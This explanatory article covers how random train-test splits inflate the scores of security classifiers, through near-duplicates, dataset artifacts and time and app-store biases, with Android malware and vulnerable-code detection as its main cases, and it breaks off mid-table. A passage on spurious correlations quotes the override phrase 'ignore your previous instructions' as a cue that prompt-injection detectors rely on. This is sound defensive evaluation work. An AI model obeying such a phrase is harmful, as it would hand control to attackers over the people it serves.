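# Random train-test splits in security classifier evaluation: near-duplicates, dataset artifacts and artifact-only baselines

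## What a random split measures, and two ways it goes wrong

A security classifier sorts items such as Android apps, source-code functions, network traffic or messages to a language model into attacks and benign items. Attacks on language models are often prompt injections, which are text planted in the model's input to make it follow an attacker's instructions. Developers usually build a classifier with machine learning. They fit a model to one part of a pool of labelled examples (the training set) and count how often it is right on the rest (the test set). They hold examples back because a model that only repeated the labels it had already seen would score perfectly on old examples and be useless on new ones, as explained in *Cross-validation*, a chapter in the manual of the popular Python library scikit-learn. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls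 this division the one simple trick that machine learning depends on.

A random split, the usual method, assigns each example to training or test by chance, typically keeping the proportion of attacks equal in both sets (a "stratified" split). This is easy and often sound. But it can also produce a high score for a detector that recognises very little, because the pool holds several copies of the same attack, or because the way people collected the data left a recognisable trace in one of the two classes.

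Recall, also called the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of attacks that the classifier flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), and it is low if either is low. Macro-F1 averages the F1 of each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

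These metrics all depend on a threshold, the score above which the classifier raises an alarm. AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign example. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. TPR at 1% FPR is a stricter measure. It is the share of attacks caught when the threshold is set so that 1% of benign examples trigger an alarm.

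Even very good true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) can mean little without the ratio of benign items to attacks. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) describe a detector with 99% TPR at 1% FPR, used where there are 100 benign items for every attack. It raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches, so its precision is just under 50%. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and benign items, its precision would be 99%.

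### What the score estimates

If the examples in the pool are independent draws from one source of data, each test example is another draw that the model has not seen. The average score over the test set is therefore an unbiased estimate of performance on future draws from that source. The uncertainty is sampling error. With 1,000 test attacks and a recall of 0.90, the standard error is about one percentage point.

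Cross-validation applies the same idea to the whole pool. The developer divides the data into k parts ("folds"), trains on all but one, tests on the remaining one, and repeats until every fold has been the test set. The reported score is the average across folds. If the assignment to folds is random, cross-validation has the same strengths and faults as a single random split. A small spread in scores between folds is no evidence against those faults, because folds drawn from the same pool resemble one another. Stratifying makes the folds even more alike and, according to the scikit-learn manual, can artificially shrink the spread.

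The estimate supports a narrow claim, that the detector will do about as well on more data of exactly this kind, and even that depends on the examples being independent. Concluding that the detector recognises attacks also requires the pool to resemble what the detector will face in use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, separate these conditions in their taxonomy of leakage, which is information that helps a model in the evaluation but would not be available in real use. The taxonomy has separate entries for duplicates across the two sets, input features that stand in for the answer, and test sets that differ from the population the claim is about. Their survey found leakage in 17 fields, including computer security, with 329 affected papers. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) similarly distinguishes leakage that arises in the split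 from leakage introduced when the dataset was built.

Both problems are common in security research. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from the leading security conferences and found that sampling bias, meaning data that poorly represent the real problem, was at least partly present in 90% of them. They found data snooping, which is training with information that would be unavailable in practice, in 73%. They marked spurious correlations as present in only 20%, but that figure is probably low because the reviewers often could not tell whether such correlations were present when a paper did not try to explain its model's decisions.

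### Near-duplicates

A near-duplicate is an example that differs from another only by small edits, a paraphrase or a filled-in template. Researchers choose how similar examples must be to count as near-duplicates. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of data-centre hardware, groups images whose 64-bit fingerprints differ from a common centre in at most 6 bits. *Gate AI* (2026) clusters text prompts whose sets of five-character fragments overlap by 80% or more. Under any such rule, the members of a cluster are not independent, because the label of one is a strong predictor of the labels of the others.

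How often does a random split separate them? Say that each example goes to training with probability 0.8 and to test with probability 0.2, independently of the others. Take a test example from a cluster of m copies. It has m − 1 siblings, and each of them lands in the test set with probability 0.2. All of them do so with probability 0.2^(m−1). In every other case at least one sibling is in training:

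P(at least one sibling in training) = 1 − 0.2^(m−1)

When 80% of the data is used for training, a test example from a pair of near-duplicates has an 80% chance of having its relative in the training data. The chance of having at least one relative there is 96% for a cluster of three and 99.8% for a cluster of five, so nearly every test example from a cluster of three or more has one. Cross-validation with more folds raises the chance further because each training set is larger. For a pair, it is about 90% with ten folds and 100% when every example forms its own fold.

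The share of test items with a near-duplicate in training depends on how much of the pool lies in clusters. In *E-Waste-Bench*, 75% of the test images had a near-duplicate in training under a random split, and none did when the split kept clusters whole. In *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, Allamanis (2018) calculated the same share for ten public collections of source code, with 60% of the files in training. The share ranged from 5.7% to 77.8%, even though the creators of all ten collections had already taken steps to remove exact copies.

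The effect on recall is a weighted average. Let q be the share of test attacks with a sibling in training, r_seen the recall on those attacks, and r_new the recall on the others. Then

reported recall = q · r_seen + (1 − q) · r_new

In an invented example, 60% of the attacks in a pool lie in clusters of five and the rest have no copies. Under an 80/20 random split, q, the expected share of test attacks with a sibling in training, is 0.60 × 0.998, or about 0.599. The detector catches 99% of the attacks that have a sibling in training and 60% of the new ones, so the reported recall is 0.599 × 0.99 + 0.401 × 0.60, or about 0.83. That is a fair forecast for more data with the same pattern of repetition, but a user who expects the detector to catch 83% of new attacks will see it catch 60%.

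Rearranging the formula shows that the reported recall exceeds r_new by q · (r_seen − r_new), which is 0.23 in the example. Smaller clusters narrow this gap only slightly. If the same 60% of attacks lay in pairs, q would fall to 0.48 and the reported recall only to 0.79. Publishing q is worthwhile because it lets readers calculate a lower bound on r_new, whereas the reported recall alone gives no useful bound. Since r_seen cannot exceed 1, r_new must be at least (reported recall − q)/(1 − q), or about 0.585 in the example.

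The same average holds for the false positive rate when benign examples have copies, so memorisation makes false alarms look rarer than they are. Precision and F1 do not average in this way, but the same copies also inflate them.

The clearest real example of the formula comes from outside security. Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, studied models that assign a product code to a line of purchasing text. Organisations buy the same things repeatedly, so under a random split of California purchase orders, 58.2% of test lines repeated a text the models had trained on. The strongest of the simple models, a naive Bayes classifier on word counts, classified 56.0% of the repeated lines and 31.9% of the new ones correctly. The weighted average of these two figures is 45.9%, which matches the classifier's overall accuracy.

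The result from later use was close to the lower number. In a commercial product that used the model only for items without an earlier match, human reviewers accepted 351 of 1,084 suggestions, or 32.4%. The product is Gupta's own and no outsider has verified the count, so this is mild support for the lower number at best.

Keeping all copies of a text on one side gave an overall accuracy of 40.8%, higher than the 31.9% one might expect. Gupta points out that a grouped split also leaves the training set more varied, which helps the model, and that it still lets through near-duplicates and shared brand names. In addition, the lines without a copy under the random split are mostly things that nobody bought twice, and these could be harder to classify in any case. Some of the difference between r_seen and r_new may therefore come from the difference between common and rare items, rather than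 from having seen a copy. The same caution applies to security data, since an attack that many people copy may also be a crude one.

There is also no standard amount by which a reader could discount a published score. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, planted copies of test rows in the training data of 2,047 tabular datasets and measured the rise in AUC for six kinds of model. At 10% duplication, the average rise was 0.37 standard deviations for naive Bayes, which summarises its data coarsely, and 1.11 for decision trees, which can fit single examples. Roth notes that it is an open question whether the effects would be as large for text or images.

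The direction matches what Gupta saw. Nearest-neighbour lookup, which returns the label of the most similar training item, lost 8.6 points under the grouped split, and naive Bayes lost 5.1. On a second collection, of marketplace purchases, the lookup and a fine-tuned neural network scored about the same under the random split (87.5% and 87.1%), but the network scored 2.3 to 3.6 points higher under three stricter splits. Copies can lead a developer to pick the wrong model, which is arguably worse than an inflated score.

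Duplicates sometimes belong in a test set, which is the main objection to removing them by reflex. Allamanis decides by asking what data the finished tool will work on. A code-completion tool works on code that a programmer is typing afresh, so its test set should exclude copied files, but a tool for deciphering obfuscated programs will repeatedly encounter the same pasted libraries, so its test set should include them. Kapoor and Narayanan make the same exception, counting dependence between training and test examples as leakage unless the claim is about data with the same dependence. For a mail filter that receives one phishing template a million times, r_seen is a relevant quantity. Most claims about security classifiers, though, are about attacks that nobody has catalogued yet, and for those the relevant quantity is r_new.

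### Artifacts

An artifact is a pattern in the data that comes from how people collected, generated or processed it, not from the attacks themselves. It creates a proxy feature, an input property that predicts the label in the dataset but isn't what makes an example an attack. A model that relies on this feature has learned a shortcut, a rule that works in the dataset and fails where the artifact is absent. Arp and colleagues give the example of an intrusion detector trained on data in which most attacks come from one network region. The model may learn that region's address range without learning anything about attacks.

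A toy example shows how this differs from duplication. A pool contains 1,000 prompt injections from one web forum and 1,000 benign messages from one company's customer mail. The script that saved the forum posts removed the final full stop from each, while every customer message ends with one. The rule "flag any text without a final full stop" has a recall of 1, a false positive rate of 0 and an AUC of 1 on any random test set from this pool.

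Removing every near-duplicate from the pool leaves the rule's score at 1, because all the attacks lack a full stop, not just those in a few clusters. The score also stays at 1 under a group-disjoint split by author, which keeps all of each author's texts on one side. But if 30% of attacks and 30% of benign texts in live messages lack a full stop, the rule catches 30% of the attacks, flags 30% of the benign messages, and has an AUC of 0.5.

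In general, suppose a proxy feature occurs in a fraction α of attacks and a fraction β of benign examples. A rule that flags every example with the feature has recall α, false positive rate β and, counting ties as half, an AUC of (1 + α − β)/2. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the AUC is 0.85, even though the feature has no bearing on security. A random split keeps each rate about the same in training and test. Deduplication changes the rates only if copies have the feature more or less often than the other examples do. A group-disjoint split makes the rule fail only when the feature is specific to certain groups.

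That last condition determines which artifacts a better split can catch. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a well-known archive of time-series data, raises the concern that a subject, device or recording session can contribute to both sides of the split, which lets a model pass by recognising the source instead of the class. Keeping each session on one side prevents this, but a model can still use an artifact that every session of one class shares.

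*Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026) gives an example from a safety benchmark for simulated web environments. Its creators grouped related records before splitting the data and found no exact or semantic overlap between the training, development and test sets. Simple probes based on single words, template families or the nearest neighbour still detected patterns in how the benchmark was constructed, so the paper does not present its scores as a shortcut-free measure of security reasoning.

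A model can learn to rely on the full stop instead of the attack in the text because nothing in ordinary training discourages it. Training minimises the average error on the training set. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that if an irrelevant attribute is strongly correlated with the label and easier to learn than the relevant ones, the minimum-error solution will favour it.

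*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations created by sampling from those that exist in the world. In its example of bird photographs, the background is informative outside the dataset too, because water birds appear on water more often than land birds do. A photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the water-bird pictures is informative only within that dataset. In security, correlations that exist in the world are the awkward kind. Many real prompt injections contain some version of "ignore your previous instructions", and a detector that relies on the phrase will catch real attacks until attackers stop using it. Arp and colleagues accept that a spurious correlation in one setting may be a valid signal in another, and recommend that developers define the objective beforehand and then check whether the model's cues fit it.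 That takes domain knowledge, and people may reasonably disagree.

Holding out a whole source, the obvious remedy, is impossible in the toy pool because each class has only one source. Without the forum, the training set has no attacks. No split of such a pool can separate "attack" from "came from the forum", so the developer has to collect more data. Arp and colleagues found a similar pattern in Android research, where benign apps tend to come from Google's store and malware from Chinese markets. The developer can at least measure how well the proxy features alone predict the class by fitting an artifact-only baseline, a simple model that receives only those features.

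### Other ways to split

Each alternative to the random split keeps some larger unit in one piece, and the choice of unit fixes what the score is about.

| Split | What stays on one side | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing larger than a single example | How well does the detector do on more data from this pool, copies included? |
| Group-disjoint | All examples that share a source prompt, packet capture, task or other group | Does it work on groups it has never met? |
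| By time | Everything before a date in training, everything after it in test | Would a detector trained today work on what arrives next? |
| By attack family | Every example of one kind of attack | Does it recognise a kind of attack missing from its training? |
| Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) | One complete source dataset, each in turn | Does it work on data that other people collected in another way? |

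The standard way to handle dependence between samples is a group-disjoint split, which puts all samples from a group on the same side. *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting standard for science based on machine learning, gives the medical example of keeping all samples from one patient together. This only works for groups that someone has identified. If near-duplicates have not been clustered and each prompt has one row, every group has a single row and a grouped split is equivalent to a random split.

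Splitting by time follows a rule in Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy that, when the task is to predict the future, the test set should contain nothing older than the training set. Random cross-validation breaks that rule without any visible sign. Roth could verify real timestamps for only 14 datasets, and on those, ignoring time raised AUC by 0.023 on average. A split by time does not remove copies, and perhaps it should not. Gupta left repeated purchases in the later period because organisations do reorder, and old malware also reappears.

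Benign examples have no families, so holding out an attack family does not hold out any benign text. Unless the developer also sets some benign examples aside, the false positive rate will be measured on items the model trained on. LODO can also produce a test set with only one class, because some source datasets contain only attacks or only benign text. On those datasets, neither AUC nor F1 usefully measures how well the detector separates the two. LODO also cannot expose an artifact that all the datasets share. For example, three collections of prompt injections generated by the same language model may contain the same characteristic phrasing, and leaving one out will not reveal it.

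Different splits measure performance on different kinds of new data, so their scores are not better or worse estimates of one true number. For the naive Bayes model on California purchases, Gupta reports 45.9% under a random split, 40.8% with repeated texts grouped, 41.0% on a later year and 33.7% on suppliers absent from training. The last figure is the relevant one for a new customer with unfamiliar suppliers, but it would be too low for a customer whose suppliers never change. Security classifiers show similar gaps, some much wider.

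Grouping examples by capture, author or dataset requires provenance fields, which record where each example came from, such as its source dataset, capture file or server address. Published pools often lack these fields, which limits grouping in practice. Kapoor and Narayanan call the general problem of dependence between training and test sets hard for a similar reason: the people running the evaluation may not know which examples belong together.

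## Android malware: training on later apps and recognising the app store

Researchers have measured both faults unusually clearly in Android malware, because AndroZoo, a public archive of dated apps, lets them vary the age and source of the apps separately. AndroZoo holds millions of apps from Google Play (Google's official store) and other markets. It records a date for each app and how many antivirus programs flag it on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many scanners. Researchers usually treat an app as benign if no scanner flags it and as malware if several do.

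### Knowledge of the future

A random split of apps from several years gives the training and test sets the same range of dates. If a malware family, a group of closely related malicious programs, appears in March 2016 and has 20 variants by December, an 80/20 split puts about 16 of them in the training set. The detector may then be tested on a March variant after training on variants from the following autumn, which no detector in use that March could have done. Deduplication may not remove the later variants, because they may differ too much from the March one to count as near-duplicates. Training on benign apps from late 2016 also gives the detector information from the future, because it learns how harmless apps use newly released Android functions.

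In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) call this temporal bias, meaning that the training and test sets combine dates in a way that could not happen in use. Their other term, spatial bias, has nothing to do with geography. It means an unrealistic proportion of malware. They propose three constraints on an evaluation:

1. Every app in the training set is older than every app in the test set.
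2. Within each test period, such as a month, the benign and malicious apps come from the same window of time. The same should hold in training.
3. The share of malware in the test set is close to the share in real use.

The second constraint guards against a dataset artifact. If the malware in a pool dates from 2013 and the benign apps from 2016, a detector can separate them by looking for functions that Android introduced in between. For the third constraint, Pendlebury and colleagues collected estimates of the share of Android apps that are malware, ranging from 6% to 18.8%, and settled on 10%. Developers can still tune the proportion of malware in the training set.

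### What the constraints did to the scores

Pendlebury and colleagues used 129,728 AndroZoo apps from January 2014 to December 2016, of which 12,735 were malware. They counted an app as malware if at least four scanners flagged it, and left out apps with one to three detections. For the realistic test, they trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016.

They re-evaluated three published detectors. Drebin fits a linear classifier to features it reads from the app's files without running the app. MaMaDroid models which Android functions call which others and passes the result to a random forest, a collection of decision trees. The third, which later work calls DeepDrebin, is a neural network that uses Drebin's features. The table gives F1 for the first two, with the same share of malware in the training and test sets.

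| Evaluation | Drebin, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware | Drebin, 90% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Detecting apps from the past | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Benign and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015–2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

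With a realistic share of malware, putting the apps in date order lowered Drebin's score by 0.33 and MaMaDroid's by 0.51. Both detectors did better on past apps than on future ones. Pendlebury and colleagues expected this, since training on one variant of an old family is often enough to recognise the others.

The columns for 90% malware show almost no loss because, on such a test set, a rule that flags every app has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.95. The detectors' F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.96 are no better in any useful sense. With 10% malware, the same rule has an F1 of 0.18. The F1 of up to 0.99 originally reported for MaMaDroid came from cross-validation on data with 86% malware, so that protocol had both biases. Drebin's original protocol, which used repeated random splits, had the temporal bias.

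### Area under time

A single F1 for two years of test data hides whether the detector failed at once or declined slowly. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore calculate the score for each month and summarise the curve with the area under time (AUT). For a metric f measured in N successive periods,

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [f(x_k) + f(x_{k+1})]/2, summed over k = 1, …, N − 1

where f(x_k) is the score in period k. Each term is the average of two neighbouring scores, and dividing by N − 1 keeps the result between 0 and 1. In an invented example, a detector has an F1 of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.20 in three successive periods. The neighbouring averages are 0.80 and 0.45, so the AUT is (0.80 + 0.45)/2 = 0.625. A plain average would be 0.60, because AUT gives the first and last periods half the weight of the others when there are three or more.

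A detector with a steady F1 of 0.625 has the same AUT as the one whose F1 collapsed, so readers still need the curve to see how performance changes over time. AUT does make detectors easier to compare. Over 24 months, Drebin had an AUT of 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32 and the neural network 0.64.

The ranking of the classifiers changed with the evaluation protocol. MaMaDroid ranked first by best published score but last under the constraints. Drebin and the neural network nearly tied in cross-validation with realistic proportions, but the network's performance declined less over the two years. Drebin was ahead in the first few months, so the choice between them depends on how soon the user can retrain.

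Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) published an extended version of *TESSERACT* with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They dropped MaMaDroid and tested Drebin and DeepDrebin on four years of later apps. Drebin's F1 was 0.85 under cross-validation, and its AUT over 48 months was 0.50. DeepDrebin's figures were 0.84 and 0.49. DeepDrebin led Drebin by 0.64 to 0.61 in the first two years, but this advantage had disappeared by the end of the fourth.

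The extended version also shows that mixing up the dates can lower a detector's score, whereas the first version gave the impression that it always raises it. Drebin's F1 was 0.30 when the benign and malicious apps came from different periods, compared with 0.47 in the properly dated comparison. Recognising an app's age presumably helps a detector when age and label are related in the same way in the training and test sets, and hurts it otherwise.

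### How much of the fall is real change

Random and chronological splits give different scores because malware and benign apps change over time. A random split hides this change by putting apps from every period in the training set. *DRMD* (2025), a paper on detectors that adapt over time, attributes the change to developers adding features to benign apps and malware authors imitating benign apps to avoid detection.

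Retraining gives a rough idea of how much performance a detector could recover without training on future apps. Kan and colleagues added each month's apps to the training set before testing on the next month, which respects the first constraint. With a label for every app, Drebin's AUT rose from 0.50 to 0.79 and DeepDrebin's from 0.49 to 0.82, close to their cross-validation scores. Part of the gain may come from having more training data. Still, the result suggests that a random split predicts performance tolerably well for an organisation that labels everything promptly, but very poorly for one that trains once.

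The full schedule needed 201,490 labels over four years, or about 138 a day, which few organisations could manage. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day. The simulation also uses better labels than an analyst would have had at the time, because scanners' verdicts take about a year to settle. Labelling only the 1% of apps about which the detector was least certain, 1,993 in all, still worked fairly well, bringing Drebin to 0.63 and DeepDrebin to 0.65.

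The size of the effect also depends on the type of file. Kan and colleagues tested a detector of malicious PDFs on ten weeks of later files and got an AUT of 0.97, though they acknowledge that ten weeks may be too short for much to change. For Windows programs, the AUT was 0.80 over 21 months, and recall fell sharply at the start of 2018. Ageing cannot explain all of that fall, because the dataset's creators deliberately chose more elusive malware for 2018, and a date split cannot separate ageing from other changes that happen at the same time.

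### Recognising the app store

Ordering the apps by date doesn't correct for differences in where they came from. Arp and colleagues used AndroZoo to measure the pattern mentioned earlier, of benign apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese markets. A randomly drawn app had a roughly 80% chance of coming from Google Play, while an app flagged by at least ten scanners had a 70% chance of coming from a Chinese market.

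Apps from different stores differ in many ways, any of which can become a proxy feature. *Beyond Google Play* (2018) compared Google Play with 16 Chinese markets, covering more than 6.2 million apps, and found that their apps contain different sets of third-party libraries, such as those for advertising and tracking. It also found that 57% of developers on Google Play published in none of the Chinese markets.

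To measure the effect, Arp and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from the Chinese markets Anzhi and AppChina to one, and 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play to the other. At least ten scanners had flagged each malicious app. The researchers then trained linear classifiers on each dataset, using either Drebin's features or those of another detector, Opseqs.

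| Measure | Drebin, Chinese malware | Drebin, Google Play malware | Opseqs, Chinese malware | Opseqs, Google Play malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |
| F1 | 0.970 | 0.886 | 0.851 | 0.722 |

Taking malicious and benign apps from the same store lowered recall by 0.118 with Drebin's features and by 0.149 with Opseqs's. Accuracy barely changed because ten in every eleven apps were benign. The web address play.google.com, a proxy for the app's store, was among the five features that pointed most strongly to a benign app.

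This experiment does not show how much of the drop comes from the shortcut. The malware changed along with the store, and malicious apps on Google Play may be harder to detect because they had to get past Google's checks. Arp and colleagues also deliberately ignored dates, so all the scores are probably too high.

Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, ran a more direct test. They trained five detectors on benign apps from Google Play and malware from other markets, then reversed the sources in the test set. Each training set had 20,000 apps in equal classes, and each test set had 5,000, of which 10% were malware. Drebin's results show the pattern:

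| Training apps | Test apps | Drebin's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All from Google Play | All from Google Play | 0.776 |
| All from Google Play | All from other markets | 0.265 |
| All from other markets | All from Google Play | 0.415 |
| Benign from Google Play, malware from other markets | Same arrangement | 0.899 |
| Benign from Google Play, malware from other markets | Arrangement reversed | 0.082 |
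| Both classes half from each source | All from Google Play | 0.740 |
| Both classes half from each source | All from other markets | 0.659 |

The arrangement that lets the detector use the store gave a higher score than any that does not, and reversing it made the detector nearly useless. The other four detectors fell from between 0.814 and 0.936 to between 0.061 and 0.080. Moving to an unfamiliar store also lowers the score, as the results of 0.265 and 0.415 show, so the shortcut does not explain the whole fall. But the reversed test contained both kinds of store that the detector had trained on and still produced the lowest score, which is hard to explain unless the detectors were largely sorting apps by store.

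No real market has all its benign apps from small stores and all its malware from Google, so the 0.082 score shows that the detector relied on the app store but doesn't predict how it would perform in use. The result from the mixed training set is more practical. With each source equally represented in both classes, Drebin did nearly as well on each store as a detector trained on that store alone. Chow and colleagues recommend using the same mix of stores for both classes and reporting a separate score for each store.

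### Artifacts that survive a date split

Two widely used datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, satisfy *TESSERACT*'s constraints, but their benign apps and malware still differ in where they come from. In APIGraph, 99.99% of the benign apps appear on Google Play, and 82% of the malware comes from VirusShare, a malware collection. In Transcendent, 95% of the benign apps and 49% of the malware appear on Google Play. When Chow and colleagues trained on one year and tested on the next, Drebin's AUT averaged 0.88 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent over the same period.

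App stores are only one possible reason for that gap. APIGraph counts an app as malware only if at least 15 scanners flag it, while Transcendent requires only 4, so APIGraph probably leaves out the harder cases. The two also take their dates from different sources. The comparison does show that two evaluations can both train on earlier apps and test on later ones and still get results that differ by 0.16.

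The Transcendent dataset also has this problem, since 38% of its malware but only 3% of its benign apps come from Anzhi. It appears to be the same dataset as that of Kan and colleagues, because both have exactly the same number of apps from the same years. If so, some of the AUT of 0.50 may also come from recognising the store.

A date split also depends on accurate dates. Both versions of *TESSERACT* use the date the app's code file was last modified. Pendlebury and colleagues compared about 25,000 of these dates with when VirusTotal first received the apps, and found that they matched. Chow and colleagues are more doubtful, because attackers can easily alter the date and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. Their industrial partners also confirmed that old malware returns to circulation, in which case its original date is years earlier than when users encounter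 it. For evaluations of a particular store, Chow and colleagues recommend the date the app appeared there. Dates from AndroZoo's crawler or VirusTotal were poor substitutes, and in some years VirusTotal's dates for malware tracked Google Play's hardly better than random dates did.

### Re-evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly confirms that performance falls under date splits. *McNdroid* (2026) trained several kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and found much lower F1 on later years than on a test set from the same distribution, though the most distant years were not always the worst. *AndroTruth* (2025) studied the related task of naming a malware sample's family, and kept only families that also appeared in training. The AndMFC classifier still reached only 11.5% accuracy when the data was split at 2020 and 29.9% when it was split at 2022, far below its result under random five-fold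 cross-validation. New families are therefore not the only reason classifiers become less accurate over time, because known families change too.

Chow and colleagues also built a newer dataset that addresses dates, stores and proportions together. It has 196,450 apps from 2021 to 2023, all from Google Play and ordered by upload date, and 10% of them are malware. The five detectors had average AUTs between 0.27 and 0.46, with Drebin at 0.43. The range was 0.55 to 0.61 with the same amount of malware but far fewer benign apps, which raised the malware share to 42%. These scores are the best available estimate for detectors that nobody retrains, though the detectors are older designs and the task uses a strict definition that counts an app as malware after two detections.

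A detector can also score well on a single date split by chance. On Transcendent, the detector MalScan had a one-year AUT of 0.83 when trained on 2017, ahead of Drebin's 0.80, but it lost to Drebin by a wide margin in each of the three earlier pairs of years. Chow and colleagues propose reporting the mean and standard deviation of AUT over successive training years. Drebin's mean is 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.06, while MalScan's mean is 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.16. Only 7 of the 42 Android datasets they surveyed came with an evaluation on more than one date split. AUT itself is used more widely than this kind of repeated evaluation. For example, one track of the benchmark that *DeepTrust* (2025) entered ranks detectors by AUT, with training apps from 2017–2019 and four test rounds from 2020–2022.

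Some developers now claim that replacing the trained classifier with a system of AI agents prevents ageing altogether. In *Moirae* (2026), the accuracy of an older detector, CL-Malware, fell from 92.5% on apps from 2017 to 61.5% on apps from 2021. The agent system, which was not trained on labelled apps, stayed between about 87% and 92%. Its recall in 2021 was about 77%, so it missed nearly a quarter of the malware despite its high accuracy. *MARD* (2026) goes further, calling a similar system "profoundly immune to temporal aging". It reports 71.4% for CL-Malware in 2021, about ten points higher than *Moirae* does, which suggests that the choice of test apps strongly affects measured accuracy.

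The first constraint is hard to enforce for such systems. A language model released in the past few years was probably trained on public reports about 2021 malware, including the names and behaviour of families in the test set. Skipping training on labelled apps does not remove that knowledge. A convincing test would use only malware that appeared after the model's training cutoff.

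## Vulnerable code: copied functions and word counts

A vulnerability detector labels source code as vulnerable or safe, usually one function (a named block of code) at a time. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) reviewed 81 papers from leading software-engineering and security venues and found that 88% defined the task this way.

Labels usually come from security fixes. When developers repair a known vulnerability, they save the edit as a commit. Dataset builders collect these commits and label the old version of every changed function as vulnerable. They label the new version and the functions that the commit didn't change as safe. This method yields hundreds of thousands of examples with little effort, but it introduces many copies and wrong labels.

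### Where the copies come from

A fork, a separate project that began as a copy of another, contains most of the original's functions, and its maintainers often apply the same fixes. Commits also add copies. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) found two commits in one dataset that fixed the same catalogued vulnerability, with one copy of the function in the training set and the other in the test set. Developers also repair the same mistake in several functions at once, and a random split spreads these near-identical repairs across both sets.

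The vulnerable and repaired versions of a function are near-duplicates with opposite labels. If the repaired version is in the training set and the vulnerable one is in the test set, a detector that looks up the most similar training example will give the wrong answer, so these pairs can lower its score.

Ding and colleagues measured the overlap by removing differences in spacing and comparing every vulnerable test function with the whole training set. The training set contained exact copies of 18.9% of these functions in CVEfixes, 12.7% in BigVul, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in Devign. DiverseVul had already been deduplicated, but without first standardising the spacing, so copies with different indentation remained.

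### PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues then built PrimeVul, a dataset meant to avoid these faults. They merged four earlier collections, stripped out spaces and line breaks, and computed a hash of each function, a short fingerprint of its text. They kept one function per hash, so no vulnerable test function had an exact copy in the training set. But renaming one variable gives a function a different hash, so near-duplicates can remain.

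PrimeVul also has stricter labels. A function counts as vulnerable if it is the only one the security commit changed, or if the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database points to it. In manual checks, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct, compared with 24% for Devign.

The oldest 80% of the data, by commit date, is for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing. All functions from one commit stay in the same set, so the split is group-disjoint as well as chronological. The whole dataset has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions.

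Ding and colleagues trained five language models for code on BigVul and on PrimeVul. The table gives their F1 scores.

| Model | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CodeBERT | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| UniXcoder | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| StarCoder2 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

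StarCoder2's fall from 0.68 to 0.18 is a fairer comparison of the two benchmarks than the headline fall from 0.68 to 0.03. The model that scored 0.03 was trained on BigVul, which has poor labels, and tested on a different dataset. For both the 0.68 and the 0.18, the model was trained and tested on the same kind of data.

Vulnerable functions are somewhat rarer in PrimeVul than in BigVul, which by itself lowers F1. The true positive rate also fell, and it does not depend on how common they are. With the false positive rate held to at most 0.5%, StarCoder2 caught 31% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul and 10% of those in PrimeVul.

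Exact copies explain only a small part of this. They can raise recall on BigVul by at most 12.7 percentage points, because only 12.7% of its vulnerable test functions have a copy in the training set. The rest must come from near-duplicates, dates, labels and the choice of functions. Ding and colleagues changed all of these together, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the random split contributed.

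### A neural network against three-token fragments

Arp and colleagues, whose app-store experiment exposed an artifact in Android data, also re-examined VulDeePecker, a neural network that reads code as a sequence. They used 39,757 code snippets involving buffers (fixed-size areas of memory), 26% of them vulnerable. Following the original method, they replaced names and numbers with placeholders and cut each snippet to 50 tokens (words, numbers or symbols).

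For comparison, they trained a linear classifier on short runs of tokens, regardless of where each run occurs in the snippet. Runs of three tokens worked best. They also tried AutoSklearn, which automatically combines standard models.

| Model | Parameters | AUC | TPR at 2.9% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 1,200,000 | 0.984 | 0.818 |
| Linear classifier, three-token runs | 66,000 | 0.986 | 0.963 |
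| AutoSklearn | 850,000 | 0.982 | 0.894 |

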